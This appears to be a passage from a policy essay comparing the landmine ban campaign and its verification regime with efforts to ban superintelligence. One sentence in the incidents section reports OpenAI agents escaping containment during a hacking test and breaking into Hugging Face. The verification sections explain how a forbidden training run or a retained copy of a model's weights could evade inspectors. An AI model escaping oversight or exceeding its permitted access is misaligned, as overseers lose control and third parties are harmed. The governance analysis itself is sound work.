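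Brookings wants middle powers to build more of their own capacity and opposes using their supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they ought to avoid. It notes, however, that American companies depend on European, Japanese and Korean suppliers, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. That dependence may protect middle powers from some American demands, but it would not enable them to impose their own.

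Many of these governments are reluctant to regulate AI. ECFR writes that most middle powers are currently uninterested in joint AI rules and prioritise innovation, as Japan's AI law does. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. A government that has not required evaluations at home seems unlikely to embargo the United States to make it require them.

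Leicht goes further and argues that trying to constrain frontier developers through middle powers' domestic laws is counterproductive. He points to repeated delays in carrying out the EU's AI Act, and argues that an American government that treats control over AI as a strategic necessity will not let international rules bind it. The evidence of the last few years mostly supports him on what middle powers are willing to do, but it is less informative about what they could do together, because they have not tried.

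Restraining frontier AI without the United States and China will probably get harder as other countries become more dependent. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. For example, Japan's planned computing cluster for robotics models will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings, which will expose it to American export rules.

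Of the three kinds of pressure, conditional market access is the most realistic, and it could probably obtain testing and incident reports from companies that want to sell in those markets. Control of the chip supply could slow China, and might slow the United States if several suppliers kept cooperating despite retaliation that none has yet faced. Neither is likely to stop a superpower determined to build superintelligence. The agreement with the 20 per cent threshold is meant to do that, but it would work only if governments believed the alternative was worse than economic war with their main supplier, and few show any sign of believing this. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis that expects meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

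## How did mines become a humanitarian question, and could frontier AI?

Supporters of the Ottawa Process won governments over by changing how people thought about mines, without using economic pressure. When the ICBL started in 1992, most armies treated mines as ordinary equipment. Five years later, more than 120 governments agreed that no army should have them. Whether anyone could do the same for frontier AI depends on how the campaigners did it, and on how much of their success was due to the kind of weapon they opposed.

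### How the argument changed

Defence ministries admitted that mines hurt civilians, but they blamed careless users. Collins reports that in April 1995 Canada's defence minister, David Collenette, wrote of the "irresponsible and indiscriminate use" of mines. If careless use was the problem, governments needed to enforce the existing rules, and trained armies could keep their mines. Collenette also said that Canada had to include mines in its plans until every country had dealt with the problem.

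The campaigners started from what mines did to people. Six groups founded the ICBL, and several of them had fitted artificial limbs or cleared minefields. Survivors also spoke for themselves, and diplomats found it much harder to argue with them than with casualty estimates. Kenneth Rutherford, who later wrote *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, lost both legs to a mine in Somalia in 1993 and helped found a survivors' network. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had also lost both legs, received the Nobel Peace Prize on the ICBL's behalf.

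Governments controlled most of the information about mines until aid and human rights groups began collecting their own. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) describes how Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch used fieldwork in Cambodia to show that civilians made up the vast majority of casualties. The two groups presented mines as a public health crisis, a subject doctors knew more about than generals did.

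The case against mines was also legal. The laws of war forbid weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or that cause unnecessary suffering. By the summer of 1995 Mines Action Canada had adopted the ICRC's position that mines broke these rules however an army used them. On this view, better discipline would not solve the problem, because even if an army maps and fences its minefields, a mine can still explode under a civilian ten years later.

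The ICRC asked military experts to examine the claim that armies needed mines, and in March 1996 it published their study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* The experts looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the winner. They concluded that mines had limited and questionable military value, and that the harm they did to people outweighed it. Two retired Canadian officers signed the study, and Canada's foreign ministry promoted it as a military point of view.

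The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because few weapons decide a war by themselves, and a minefield can save a platoon without changing the outcome. But the experts only had to raise enough doubt about the military value of mines that a general could no longer settle the question by saying he needed them.

An army may normally use any weapon that the law does not forbid, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a ban. Once campaigners had documented the harm mines did, the burden shifted to the governments that kept them. Sixteen senior American officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended mines in a letter to a Senate committee, but even they said they would accept a ban once the main producers gave up their mines or the United States had an alternative. By September 1997, when Clinton ordered the Pentagon to look for replacements, the Americans were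 mostly arguing about how much longer they would need mines.

Governments could accept the ban without admitting past violations. Maslen and Herby recount that Austria's first draft prohibited mines because they were "excessively injurious" and indiscriminate. Some delegations complained that this implied they had been breaking the law, so Austria removed that reason from the ban. The preamble still cites the underlying principles.

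Critics doubted that the moral argument had achieved so much. David Lenarcic, whose monograph Collins discusses, held that armies could use mines properly and that better controls were more realistic than a ban. Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby made the more damaging point that the states that signed had already come to doubt the value of mines, while those that refused said they had no substitute. On this reading, humanitarian feeling prevailed because the signatories gave up little. Doug Roche, a Canadian disarmament advocate, similarly called mines "almost a peripheral security concern" for major governments, unlike nuclear weapons. The critics are probably right that the ban could succeed only because the signatories had little to lose militarily. But that alone was not enough, since armies had gone on laying mines for decades despite their doubtful value.

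### Campaigners outside the room and inside it

The ICBL and the ICRC wanted the same ban, but only the ICBL could publicly attack a government's position. The ICRC works on both sides of wars and has to stay neutral, so it could not campaign against particular governments. Its neutrality gave it access to ministries and armed forces that seldom listened to campaigners, and its staff included professional officers who worked with armies on the laws of war.

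Beier and Crosby criticised the ICRC for debating mines on the military's terms, because this left the wider use of force unquestioned. Collins thinks this criticism is unfair, since officers wrote the study. The ICRC would probably have gained little by refusing the debate. Defence ministries would have kept saying they needed mines, and nobody with military experience would have contradicted them.

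Kamnerdrat writes that campaigners also worked inside the negotiations, circulating legal drafts and criticising government proposals during the talks in Vienna and Bonn. The political scientist Max Cameron, quoted by Collins, says they had to sit in the hallways during some expert meetings, although they believed they knew more than many of the delegates. He still thought they could claim to have discussed every word of the treaty. Their most visible contribution was the clause on helping survivors return to work and social life.

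Working so closely with governments could have compromised the campaigners' independence. In the summer of 1997 a Canadian official told Mines Action Canada that he could perhaps understand an exception for Korea, and Axworthy was telling journalists much the same. Celina Tuttle, the group's coordinator, replied to the official, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" The coalition warned its members that governments might gut the treaty.

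A few weeks later, Canada supported giving the United States extra time in Oslo. Valerie Warmington, who chaired Mines Action Canada, was there as a member of the Canadian delegation. She told her colleagues at home, who put out a press release accusing Canada of "selling out" the treaty to American policy. They ended the release by praising Canada and saying that the United States could always sign later.

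Pressure at home worked best where governments depended on public opinion. Kamnerdrat credits Handicap International, a French aid group, with stirring up enough anger about civilian injuries to make the French government abandon the Conference on Disarmament. The change of government in 1997 must have helped too. In Canada, polls and many letters persuaded the foreign ministry that the public wanted a ban. Around the end of 1995, the government let that ministry, rather than the defence department, take the lead on mines. When Canada announced a moratorium in January 1996, Mines Action Canada complained that it "banned the use of landmines unless needed" and left the stockpile untouched.

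These methods did less in countries where the army ran or strongly influenced the government, and some countries had no national campaign. The methods also drew objections in democracies. The Canadian scholars Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver asked who had elected the campaigners, and Lenarcic feared that the campaigners had made the government their hostage. Cameron answered that Axworthy's deadline had stunned the campaigners as much as the diplomats, so they could hardly have forced it on him.

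When Canada surveyed participants at the signing, they named the partnership with campaigners and the humanitarian character of the debate among the main reasons for success. Only 201 of about 2,400 people replied, fewer than 40 of them from Africa. Most respondents supported the treaty, so the results mainly show why its supporters thought it succeeded.

### Diana and the Nobel Peace Prize

By the time Diana died, 97 governments had already promised in Brussels to sign a treaty before the end of the year, so her death can't explain why there was one. Her visits to mine victims may have mattered more, because governments were still deciding when she made them.

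Princess Diana's death brought the world's press to Oslo, which made it embarrassing for a delegation to be caught weakening the text. Maslen and Herby consider the media attention obviously significant, along with political will and Selebi's chairing. But the two-thirds rule and the African delegations would have made the ban hard to weaken even without the press there.

The Nobel Peace Prize came three weeks after 89 states adopted the treaty in Oslo. A campaigner at Human Rights Watch recalls that he and his colleagues were suddenly meeting ministers and heads of state, where they had previously seen junior embassy staff. As evidence of the prize's effect, he cites the increase from those 89 states to the 122 that signed in Ottawa.

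That comparison overstates the prize's effect. The 89 were the states taking part in Oslo, whereas 97 had signed the Brussels Declaration and Lawson counted 107 supporters that summer. From those figures, the increase was 25 or 15 instead of 33. The prize also had longer to influence governments than the Human Rights Watch account suggests. Nearly eight weeks passed between the announcement and the signing, not less than a month, and Canada was lobbying for signatures during that time anyway. Still, in November Naidoo and McMillin were predicting no more than 100 signatures, so governments were committing faster than informed observers expected. The prize probably brought in some of the late signatories, but the treaty would have had around 100 without it.

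### A danger without survivors

A campaign against frontier AI would have to do without much of this material. The worst outcome it would warn of, a superintelligence escaping human control and killing or overpowering everyone, has not happened, so there are no survivors to testify and no cases for doctors to count.

Kamnerdrat, a master's student at Peking University whose paper appears on the Thai foreign ministry's website, compares the Ottawa Process with the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013. Kamnerdrat found that the newer campaign has been hurt because the harm it describes is nearly all in the future, so opponents have dismissed its warnings as futuristic. Public pressure persuaded Britain and France to abandon the consensus forum over mines, but the campaign against autonomous weapons has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council to do the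 same.

The campaign also quarrelled over its message. Its leaders wanted to talk only about protecting civilians and pressed allied scientists to drop their arguments about arms races, which they thought less moving. This alienated some of the experts. The paper relies on other people's research for this account and does not discuss frontier AI, where the difficulty with futuristic harms would be greater because people already know what a gun does, even if a machine aims it.

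Critics of the extinction warnings already make this argument. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to estimates such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, calling them a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public by looking like a measurement. He has a commercial interest in the question, but he is right that nobody has derived these numbers from a record of past cases. The ICRC's casualty estimates were also rough, but they were based on real patients.

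Other harms from AI do have victims. In January 2026 Étienne Brisson, who runs a support group for people harmed by chatbots, spoke to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, he cited 80 hospitalisations and dozens of deaths among users. He attributed these figures to OpenAI, and they should be checked before anyone relies on them. Even if he was right, the toll is smaller than that of mines, which killed and injured thousands every year. The cause is also easier to dispute than with a mine injury, because a suicide usually has several causes and a company will point to the others.

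Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the head of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the same committee that suicides, scams and cyberattacks were early warning signs (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He said they needed attention but did not in themselves justify action by the whole government, and that they mattered because of where AI was heading. Michael Barrett, an MP on the committee, replied that Parliament might first have to deal with the harms already occurring.

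Barrett's reply shows a difficulty that the mine campaigners never faced. They wanted to ban the same kind of device that had taken survivors' legs. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself is not a superintelligence, and his parents' testimony leads most naturally to rules for chatbots. Barrett asked about criminal penalties for deepfakes and legal duties on technology companies. Such rules could save lives, but they would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. A campaign that relied on today's victims might therefore win a law that does not prevent what its founders most feared.

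The public also likes AI products. Civilians had no use for anti-personnel mines, but 72 per cent of teenagers in an American survey cited by another MP had used an AI companion at least once. Governments have invested in the industry too. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn of 2026, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

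Campaigners deal with this by narrowing what they want banned. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he writes that his demand does not concern AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. The ICBL similarly left anti-tank mines out of its demands, so armies had less to lose.

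However, a ban on superintelligence would still hurt the companies, even if chatbot users lost nothing. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that the companies' valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs. The ban would rule out much of what developers are promising their shareholders.

### Banning a weapon before it had victims

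The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence that governments can act before a weapon has left survivors. These lasers would have permanently blinded enemy soldiers. The ICRC began gathering experts on them in 1989, and in October 1995 the CCW's parties prohibited their use and transfer under the consensus rule, months before the same rule led to the weak protocol on mines. Maslen and Herby saw the ban as "a basis for hope" and asked whether appalling numbers of civilians had to die before governments would regulate each new weapon.

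Several things made that ban easier than a ban on superintelligence. People could imagine the harm without a theory, because everyone knows what blindness is and doctors could predict what a given beam would do to an eye. Any army could expect its own soldiers to be among the victims. No company's future depended on the weapon. Armies also kept the lasers they cared about, since the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people, not range-finders or guidance beams that blind someone by accident.

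A superintelligence ban has some of these advantages. Its supporters say that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. If governments believed this, even the leading countries would have a selfish reason to stop, whether or not they cared about foreigners. But experts dispute this prediction, whereas nobody disputed that a strong enough laser would blind people.

Some AI campaigners have tried to shift the burden of proof in advance. In October 2025 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatures soon afterwards. The signatories would lift the ban only after scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Developers would have to prove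 their case, as armies had to with mines. But the ICBL had several years of evidence when it shifted the burden, while the signatories are asking governments to shift it on the basis of a warning.

### Incidents and insiders

Events in 2026 have provided some evidence. In July a large group of OpenAI agents escaped containment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of November the Canadian government said that attackers using AI had struck its systems. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

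Neither event gives a campaign an injured person to present to a committee. In the Canadian case, people were the attackers and used AI as a tool. The Hugging Face attack is closer to what ControlAI fears because the agents did something their makers had not intended. It makes those fears harder to dismiss as futurism, much as fieldwork in Cambodia made it harder to blame mine injuries on a few careless soldiers.

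People in the AI industry who warn about its dangers resemble the retired officers who signed *Friend or Foe*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives and that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed, which was more than any arms manufacturer did for the ICBL.

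But the officers who testified against mines drew on 26 past conflicts and had no product to protect. When an AI company asks for rules, its rivals suspect its motives. Gomez accused the leading firms of trying "to pull up the ladder behind them" by setting standards that smaller companies could not meet. The executives have also asked only for a slower pace, which Miotti insists would do nothing about the danger of extinction. The most famous people to warn of that danger therefore reject his conclusion. Coxon is harder to dismiss, because he criticised companies he had worked for.

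Politicians have mostly responded by treating AI as a matter of national security. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this makes restrictions more likely, because governments will accept higher economic costs for security than for technology policy. In the United States, for example, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, close to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

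The mine campaigners moved their issue out of defence ministries, where officials asked what rival armies would do, and into foreign ministries, where officials asked who was getting hurt. Collenette wanted to keep mines because other countries still had them. Officials who see AI as a security question can make the same argument about China, and some of them will want a stronger model more than a treaty. The security framing suits the feared harm better than a humanitarian one would, since a superintelligence might threaten the state itself, but it also gives every government a reason to wait for the others.

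### ControlAI in the Canadian parliament

ControlAI's work among MPs and senators is the closest thing Canada has to a landmine campaign for frontier AI. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI says that protecting Canadians from the development of superintelligence must be a "national security priority", and asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. The backers it names include Liberals, Conservatives and three former Liberal cabinet ministers, and one MP signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois.

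Samuel Buteau, who blogs as Ishual and previously worked on AI safety with the eminent AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, has done most of the lobbying. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that he has given more than 200 briefings since July 2025, and has briefed over 135 of the roughly 428 parliamentarians in both houses for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the statement. These are the campaign's own figures, though anyone can check the supporters' names.

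Support has grown slowly since the launch. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* puts the initial number at more than 30, just before the government published its AI strategy in June 2026. The campaign therefore gained about ten supporters in a period that included the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Such incidents evidently do not persuade many Canadian legislators by themselves.

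There is similar activity in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in September to support Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. The government said that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports. Eleven MPs from three parties also sponsored an amendment that would make ministers report on the causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

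The ICBL worked on a larger scale. When it won the Nobel prize, the committee credited it with more than 1,000 affiliated organisations. Aid workers, doctors, veterans and churches in dozens of countries ran their own national campaigns, and many of them would have been dealing with mines even without a treaty campaign. ControlAI has local chapters and a tool for writing to one's MP, but its Canadian results come mainly from private briefings. Briefings can win signatures with few resources, but they do not produce the sacks of letters that made a ban politically attractive to a minister in 1995.

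ControlAI is also younger. Buteau has been working for less than a year and a half, while Canada announced its support for a ban more than three years after the ICBL was founded.

The two campaigns also ask for different things. The ICBL wanted governments to give up a weapon they already owned, clear the ground and help the injured, and any government could begin this alone. ControlAI is campaigning on a problem that its allies say no country can solve by itself. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, told a Canadian committee in December 2025 that no single country should bear the economic cost of restricting dual-use technology such as data centres while others went ahead. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), he also urged countries to halt any superintelligence programmes at home, a step he thinks would serve their own interests.

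At the same hearing, Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI, used the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as his precedent rather than the Mine Ban Treaty. His choice suits the problem because the United States and the Soviet Union joined that agreement despite the Cold War. Scientists had also found a hole in the ozone layer two years earlier, so governments were responding to something they could measure. Leahy did make one argument that the mine campaigners would have recognised, that if governments publicly acknowledged the danger, they would begin to stigmatise the development of superintelligence, and a ban could follow.

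Canada's ministers have not gone that far. When asked in September whether AI posed an existential risk, AI minister Evan Solomon answered, "We take all the risks seriously." He pointed to the country's AI Safety Institute and the same day announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Bengio's work on safe AI. None of this gave ControlAI the kind of opening that Mines Action Canada got from Ouellet's "personal view" in 1995.

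## How is compliance checked, and would that work for AI?

ControlAI has asked Canada for a "trust but verify" treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty relies heavily on trust. It created no inspectorate, and its text does not contain the word "verification". Governments that agreed on banning mines argued about verification for much of 1997, and they settled for so little of it partly because of the kind of weapon they were banning.

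### The dispute over inspections

Germany wanted the treaty to include the inspections that were standard in arms control. Mexico wanted no verification, and most of the African states sympathised. Canada took a position in between, although it had long pushed for strict verification of other treaties. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, describes these positions in *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He writes that many developing countries saw inspections as a Western preoccupation, or as something for enemies like the United States and the Soviet Union.

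The ICRC wanted as much checking as governments could agree on, provided that arguing about it did not delay a clear ban. At the Bonn meeting in April, it warned against a system designed purely to catch violators (Maresca 2009, *International Meeting of Experts*). It pointed out that the laws of war had another tool, compulsory universal jurisdiction, which requires every state to prosecute or hand over suspected offenders, wherever the crime took place.

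Practical objections mattered at least as much. *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters* (Velin 1997) noted that almost anyone could assemble mines in a garage from harmless parts, whereas a nuclear weapons programme leaves "a wide trail". Canada argued that ordinary inspections would work only if countries spent millions of dollars on them, so the treaty should encourage compliance instead of punishing violations. Governments were already paying for two new inspection bodies, one for chemical weapons and one for nuclear tests. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that Central American countries wanted to be open about their mines because this would bring them help with clearance.

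Russia, which opposed the ban, said that a simple and cheap way to verify it was "totally inconceivable". Some campaigners suspected that governments raised the problem of verification to block the treaty.

Findlay writes that Austria's first draft had no provisions on checking compliance, while Maslen and Herby recall that it already included some reporting. The March draft let any member request an inspection of another, and a board of experts named by the UN Secretary-General would have had 24 hours to decide. After the Bonn talks, Austria gave that decision to a meeting of all the members and renamed the "on-site inspection" a "fact-finding mission". In Oslo, Canada led the drafting of the compliance article, which grew from seven paragraphs to twenty. Most of the additions protected the inspected state's sovereignty and trade secrets, or the safety of the experts.

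### What the members agreed to

Under Article 7, each member must report to the UN within 180 days of joining and then by 30 April every year. The report lists the member's stockpiled mines, mined areas, mines kept for training, and progress in destroying mines and closing factories. The UN circulates these reports, but no official body checks them.

Under Article 8, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can send it a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. If the answer is late or unsatisfactory, the accuser can raise the matter at the next annual meeting, ask the Secretary-General to help, or propose a special meeting. If a third of the members agree to a special meeting within 14 days, it takes place within another 14. A simple majority there can send up to nine experts to investigate, who must give 72 hours'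 notice and can stay for up to 14 days. After the experts report, the members can ask the state to correct the problem, or they can suggest steps under international law, which Findlay reads as a euphemism for sanctions or referral to a body such as the Security Council.

This procedure can take up to 59 days from the first letter to the arrival of the first inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its executive council 12 hours to decide on an inspection. But an Ottawa mission would have considerable powers once it arrived. The treaty appears to give the suspected state no right to refuse the mission. The state must also help the experts speak to anyone who may have relevant information. Findlay calls this duty unprecedented in arms control.

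Article 9 requires members to prevent and punish violations by people under their control. Switzerland also wanted to require every member to prosecute its own nationals for using mines or ordering their use, but the Oslo conference did not adopt the idea. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) count 75 members that have passed laws for the treaty and 43 that consider their existing laws sufficient. The other 46 have reported neither.

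### How the procedures have worked

The Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of five member states, deals with suspected violations informally. By June 2025, a month after the annual deadline, 25 of the 60 states that keep mines for training had not filed that year's report. Tuvalu filed its first report almost 13 years late.

The committee also had three open cases of alleged mine use, and in each the accused government was investigating itself. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its Republican Guard had laid mines near the capital in 2011. It referred the matter to a military tribunal, but the proceedings stopped, which Yemen blamed on security, political and technical problems. Sudan set up a board that cleared its army of blame in the places it could visit but could not reach the others because of fighting. Ukraine opened a criminal investigation into mines around the city of Izium.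 The committee held meetings, wrote letters and thanked all three governments for their engagement. Its account mentions no formal request for clarification and no fact-finding mission. The ICBL's *Fulfil Other Treaty Obligations* urges members to consider using Article 8 against violators.

Thailand appears to have been the first to do so, 26 years after the treaty took effect. On 24 July 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it asked the Secretary-General to obtain an explanation from Cambodia for mine incidents on their border. Cambodia's mine authority replied publicly that the mines were left over from past wars and called for a technical inquiry with neutral participants (the Thai newspaper Khaosod, 2025). Thailand asked for an independent fact-finding mission. However, the outsiders it briefed at one of the disputed sites in June 2026 were observers from ASEAN, the regional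 association, according to The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026).

### The campaigners as inspectors

Campaigners have done much of the checking that governments left out of the treaty. In 1998 the ICBL set up the Landmine Monitor, a worldwide network of researchers that keeps a central database and publishes an annual report in time for the members' meeting. The researchers have no right to enter barracks or factories. They use open sources, including the Article 7 reports, and what they learn from working in mined countries.

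Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham, who worked on the first report, summarise its findings in the UNIDIR collection. Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had apparently laid mines after signing the treaty, though Senegal denied it. Spain planned to keep 10,000 mines for training and Japan 15,000, although delegates in Oslo had spoken of thousands, not tens of thousands. The United States was storing mines in seven countries that had signed. Only 14 of the 82 governments that had ratified by then had passed laws to carry out the treaty.

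Campaigners also started two of the committee's three cases. Sudan's investigation followed allegations from the ICBL, and Ukraine's followed a Human Rights Watch report in 2023. Findlay had expected something like this, because a private group can publish an accusation that an official body would find awkward to make. But he worried that a few Western governments paid for the Monitor, which was supposed to judge their compliance as members.

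### Why governments could accept this

Findlay examined whether outsiders could detect cheating at each stage of a mine's life. Laboratories and small factories are almost impossible to spot, and smuggled mines are about as hard to find as smuggled drugs. Observers can watch a government destroy its declared stocks, but nobody can prove that it has no others. Mine-laying is much easier to detect, although often only after someone has been hurt.

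The treaty's limited checks were nearly enough for its humanitarian purpose. A hidden stockpile injures nobody until soldiers lay the mines, and then the violation tends to come to light. The total ban also helped, because a single newly laid mine proves that somebody broke the rules, so inspectors do not have to count mines. But two governments can still disagree about who laid a mine and when, as the Thai case shows.

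Governments also had little to fear if others cheated. The worst fear in arms control is "breakout", in which a state secretly builds up a forbidden weapon and suddenly gains a decisive advantage. Findlay writes that nobody seemed concerned about breakout with mines, which are widely seen as defensive. An invader that laid mines would also be using tanks, aircraft and artillery, which would be a greater threat to the victim.

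### What changes with frontier AI

An AI data centre is easier to find than a mine factory, because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. But it is hard to know what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, which would stay legal under most proposals. Finding a data centre therefore does not prove a violation the way finding a new mine does.

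A forbidden training run may also leave no victim. It produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government promised to delete a model, inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Hidden mines pose the same problem, but an army has to take them out and lay them to use them. A company or an intelligence agency could use a hidden model for its own research or hacking for years without releasing it.

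How much a cheat could gain depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. About 384 H100 chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. They would cost roughly $12 million at 2025 prices and fit in one large room. Epoch AI estimates that about 1,700 times as many chips have been smuggled into China, so a tracking system could find 99.9 per cent of the smuggled chips and still miss enough to reach the limit in a month.

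A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would need about 38,000 chips, worth about $1.2 billion. At 700 watts each, they would draw 27 megawatts before cooling. Hiding a cluster that size from satellites and power companies would be much harder than hiding a small one. A high limit is therefore easier to police than a low one, but it lets developers build more capable models. Violations will become easier to hide as algorithms improve, because developers will need smaller clusters to train equally capable models.

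Inspections under Ottawa's procedure could also come too late. If a government suspected such a run on its first day and the procedure moved at its slowest, inspectors would arrive four weeks after the run had finished.

If a secret lead in AI could be decisive, as Scher and colleagues fear, these gaps would be unacceptable. They would matter much less for harms that add up case by case, such as fraud or abusive images, because victims would report the harm.

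### The checks proposed for AI

Scher and colleagues build their system around chips, because developers need thousands of these expensive, specialised devices for frontier work. The coalition's governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, power-use data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would then count new chips as they left the factories. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

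A system for tracking AI chips needs each state to open its companies' sales and customs records. Middle powers could do part of this alone. The Netherlands could count the chipmaking machines that ASML ships, and South Korea could count its exports of high-speed memory. They could use those figures to estimate how many AI chips the world was making. But they would need help from Nvidia and Huawei to follow the chips to American or Chinese customers, and neither company could easily help if its government objected.

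Inspection burdens the host country much more. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe a precedent in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain sites and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The inspected country also gives up some secrecy. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' confidential information. An inspector in an AI data centre might see military work or a company's most valuable research, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

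A coalition of middle powers could inspect data centres on its own territory, including those that American companies run there. Its members have relatively few large clusters, so they could check one another fairly well. But a company that disliked the inspections could train its models in Texas, where the coalition would have no right to inspect.

To monitor a training run, inspectors must distinguish it from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could eventually make this distinction with fewer visits and less exposure of secrets. These mechanisms do not yet exist in the required form, and a coalition could not add them to American chips without the designers' cooperation. Buyers could ask for them as a condition of purchase, but most of the chips go to the United States.

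The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which needs far fewer chips than a large training run. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with this restriction. This method is the closest to what is already in the Mine Ban Treaty, whose fact-finders can question anyone with relevant knowledge. Human sources also have the best record of catching determined cheats. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors found it.

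Without permission from the United States or China, a coalition could encourage employees to report forbidden training by offering them visas and protection and paying their legal costs. It could also fund an AI equivalent of the Landmine Monitor, which would compare company statements with satellite images, power contracts and chip sales. Such a group could show that a developer had the means to break a limit, but it would usually need an insider to show that the developer had done so.

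### The case for a norm without inspectors

States often accept treaties that nobody can enforce. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They argue that independent inspection dates mostly from the late Cold War and the 1990s, when rivals still feared each other enough to want it but trusted each other enough to allow it. States made 17 agreements with such inspections in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Those conditions may not return for a long time.

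Unverified rules can still affect behaviour. Tefera and colleagues, writing about military AI, argue that a ban can damage the reputation even of countries that never joined it. After Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022, both countries said they would keep to New START's limits, though this was hard to confirm without inspections. Findlay thought it "churlish" to condemn the Mine Ban Treaty for its weak checks, because waiting for better ones would have meant more deaths and lost limbs. He suggested improving them afterwards, with a small secretariat and voluntary visits to stockpiles.

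The biological weapons ban is the strongest evidence against relying on a treaty without inspections. It has none, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to it. A hidden biological arsenal could have been catastrophic for the states that complied, whereas a hidden mine stockpile would have given Moscow very little. In that respect, a secret superintelligence project looks much more like biological weapons than mines. Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to stop training AI because of an unverified promise from the other.

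Middle powers, by contrast, would lose little by renouncing the largest training runs, even if others cheated, because few of them train frontier models. Their promise would also give employees of the American and Chinese companies a public standard to point to. If members adopted the rule that Switzerland failed to get in Oslo, a Canadian or French engineer who joined a forbidden project in California would risk prosecution at home, and could expect legal protection for reporting it.

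## Did the ban change what armies did, inside and outside the treaty?

The Mine Ban Treaty has had hardly any inspections since it took effect in March 1999, so its record shows how far governments will keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Most of the figures come from the Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's annual survey. The 2026 edition came out on 24 November, and Human Rights Watch, a contributor, published the main findings the same day.

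### What members gave up

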